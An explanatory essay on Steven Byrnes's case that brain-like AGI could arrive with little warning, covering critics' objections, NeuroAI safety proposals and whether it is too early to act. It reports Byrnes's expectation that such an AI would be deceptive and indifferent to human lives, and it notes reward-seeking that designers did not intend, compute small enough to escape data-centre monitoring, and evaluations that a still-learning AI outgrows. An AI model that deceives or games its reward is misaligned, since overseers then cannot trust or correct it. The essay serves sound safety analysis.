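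Byrnes expects little warning because a brain-like learner would develop differently from a language model. Language models learned by imitating human text, which made them useful early and attracted money and attention. A brain-like learner would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. For years, language models might be better at everything it could do. But he thinks that whatever allowed it to reach human level would soon take it further.

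He estimates that getting from a design that seems irrelevant to one far more intelligent than people would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most about two years. He thinks this new kind of AI will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, but adds that nobody knows.

He also expects training to need less than a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²², or 0.2% of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that much computation, and a regulator who monitored large data centres would miss them. Tests would also be less useful than usual, because the AI would keep learning and could later work out what it had failed to understand during the test.

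These numbers are guesses. Byrnes bases the computing estimate largely on his opinions about what the brain calculates, and he doesn't defend it in the post.

Byrnes has kept to this position as language models have improved. He revised his introduction to the subject in January 2026 and still considers brain-like AI a distinct and unsolved problem, according to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. In July, he published *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (reinforcement learning) and added a note to *Foom & Doom 1*. Many people expect the long series of efficiency gains in language models to continue in any new kind of AI, which would make its progress gradual. Byrnes answers that, to the extent these gains are real, they come from the models' reliance on huge amounts of data and computation, which a brain-like AI wouldn't share.

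### What his critics dispute

In the most detailed reply to Byrnes, a commenter called Ryan argues that people would first build a weaker, less efficient version, perhaps combined with language models, and run it on the largest computers available. Ryan suggests that an early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime. Another estimate in the same discussion puts a lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The early version would then need about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 30 times the EU's threshold and would be hard to hide.

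Ryan also disputes the comparison with Go. He estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computation to get from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best one, and earlier programs took many years to progress through the range of human skill. A simple principle also doesn't have to mean quick development. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a language model, but it still took years of research to make one as good as those of 2025.

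Byrnes replies that mixing in imitation wouldn't help, because the result would be no better than existing language models. He points out that people who hear something confusing ask what it means instead of learning to repeat it. This is a reasonable point about how people learn, but it doesn't rule out a useful hybrid. Engineers could use a language model for knowledge and a brain-like learner for new skills, much as Guo and colleagues combined a large model with a small spiking network.

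Another commenter argues that because natural selection improves animals in small steps, each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If there were 20 parts, researchers who found a few would have a somewhat intelligent system and a lot of work left. But someone else observes that engineers who copy the pieces of a finished steam engine may find that nothing works until they add the last one. Similarly, on a small scale, the fly that Minnick and colleagues simulated learned properly only after the team adjusted one class of synapse.

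A third objection is that there may be no missing principle. Several designs, including RWKV, roughly match the transformer but don't clearly beat it, and one commenter takes this as a sign that progress comes mainly from scale. The commenter adds that the brain may use familiar algorithms in a form nobody has recognised. But developers normally train all of these designs by backpropagation, so their similar results are weak evidence about what a new learning rule could do.

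Much depends on whether language models stall. By 2026, leading models could complete many-hour software tasks. This is some evidence against Byrnes's view, but his standard is much higher and includes founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

### How neuroscience could make AI safer

If brain-like AI is coming, Byrnes thinks one advantage is that researchers can study brains now. The steering subsystem would be the most useful part to study. An engineer has to write down a reward function before training starts, so others can examine it before the AI has learned anything.

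This weakens Bostrom's second premise, because it matters which part of the brain researchers understand first. If they discovered how the cortex learns but knew little about human drives, they could build a capable AI but would have to guess at its goals. They would be better prepared if they understood the drives first. The episode description for Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* distinguishes between "controlled AGI" and "social-instinct AGI". Roughly, designers of the first kind try to give it goals they choose, while designers of the second try to give it drives like those that lead people to care about one another.

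A good reward function wouldn't make the AI fully predictable. People with very similar drives lead very different lives, and a learner may find ways to earn reward that its designers didn't intend. In 2025 Byrnes expected that, without a conceptual advance, a brain-like AI would be deceptive and indifferent to whether people lived or died. He regards this research as preparation for a danger, not as a reason to build the AI.

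Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. They regard people as the only known generally intelligent agents, and note that people usually cope with unfamiliar situations, understand what others mean and can cooperate. They review eight ways neuroscience might help give AI these qualities, grouping them partly by DeepMind's division of technical safety into robustness, specification and assurance.

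**Robustness** means behaving well when the input is unexpected. Conventional image classifiers can mistake one object for another after changes to the image too small for a person to notice. Mineault and colleagues suggest building "digital twins" of sensory systems, which are models trained to reproduce how an animal's brain responds to images or sounds. Researchers would search the twin for whatever makes perception stable and then build that into AI.

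**Specification** means giving an AI the goals that people intend. One proposal is to infer the brain's reward functions, for instance by working backwards from an animal's choices to the rewards that would explain them. This is similar to Byrnes's study of the steering subsystem.

**Assurance** means checking that a system works as intended. Neuroscientists learn what a circuit does by recording from it, stimulating it and switching parts of it off. The same methods work better on an artificial network, because researchers can measure every unit and repeat a trial exactly. Some methods for looking inside AI models already draw on neuroscience. Of the proposals, assurance depends least on building anything brain-like.

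Mineault and colleagues recognise that people are a risky model to copy, since they fight wars, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate. They therefore recommend copying only selected features, such as robust perception and the ability to understand other minds, but acknowledge that it is very hard to forecast which properties of the brain matter for safety. To choose well, researchers would need much of the knowledge they lack according to Bostrom's second premise. The programme is best seen as a plan to gain that knowledge in time, and Mineault and colleagues describe many of its proposals as embryonic.

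Some of the work could also hasten the danger it is meant to reduce. Better cognitive architectures would make AI more capable as well as easier to check, and very detailed brain models could lead to neuromorphic AI by the route Bostrom described. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. Byrnes doubts that researchers will be good at judging which approaches do this. He complains that nearly everyone he knows of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful describes the work in safety-sounding terms such as "robustness" and "controllability". He thinks they are mostly sincere but mistaken.

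Their disagreement is partly about what to publish and fund. A method for inspecting existing networks is fairly safe to share. An account of how the cortex learns might make AI more reliable, but it could also reveal the missing principle that Byrnes hopes nobody finds soon.

### Whether it is too early to act

Sceptics can accept all of this and still think such a system is too remote to guide decisions now. Neuroscience is an old field that hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. A critic of Byrnes sees no compelling reason to expect a much better kind of AI within 5 or 10 years if language models fall short. The Human Brain Project's record is another reason to be cautious about predicted dates. Meanwhile, conventional AI is improving quickly and causing problems that researchers can study directly.

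One reply is that experiments are getting cheaper. According to a commenter on Byrnes's post, a training run with about as much computation as a human lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 in 2030, so more people will be able to test new learning rules at a realistic size. Even so, the commenter gives general AI only about a 20% chance of arriving within ten years if current progress stalls.

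Byrnes adds that 25 years isn't a long time to prepare for something so dangerous, since people plan that far ahead for climate change and retirement. This is a good argument for slow, inexpensive research, such as the study of social drives, but a weaker one for regulation. Nobody knows what the dangerous design would look like, and Byrnes himself thinks it hopeless to regulate researchers who publish small experimental models. Eth's plan to change the order in which technologies arrive is even harder to act on, because it depends on knowing roughly when each would have arrived anyway.
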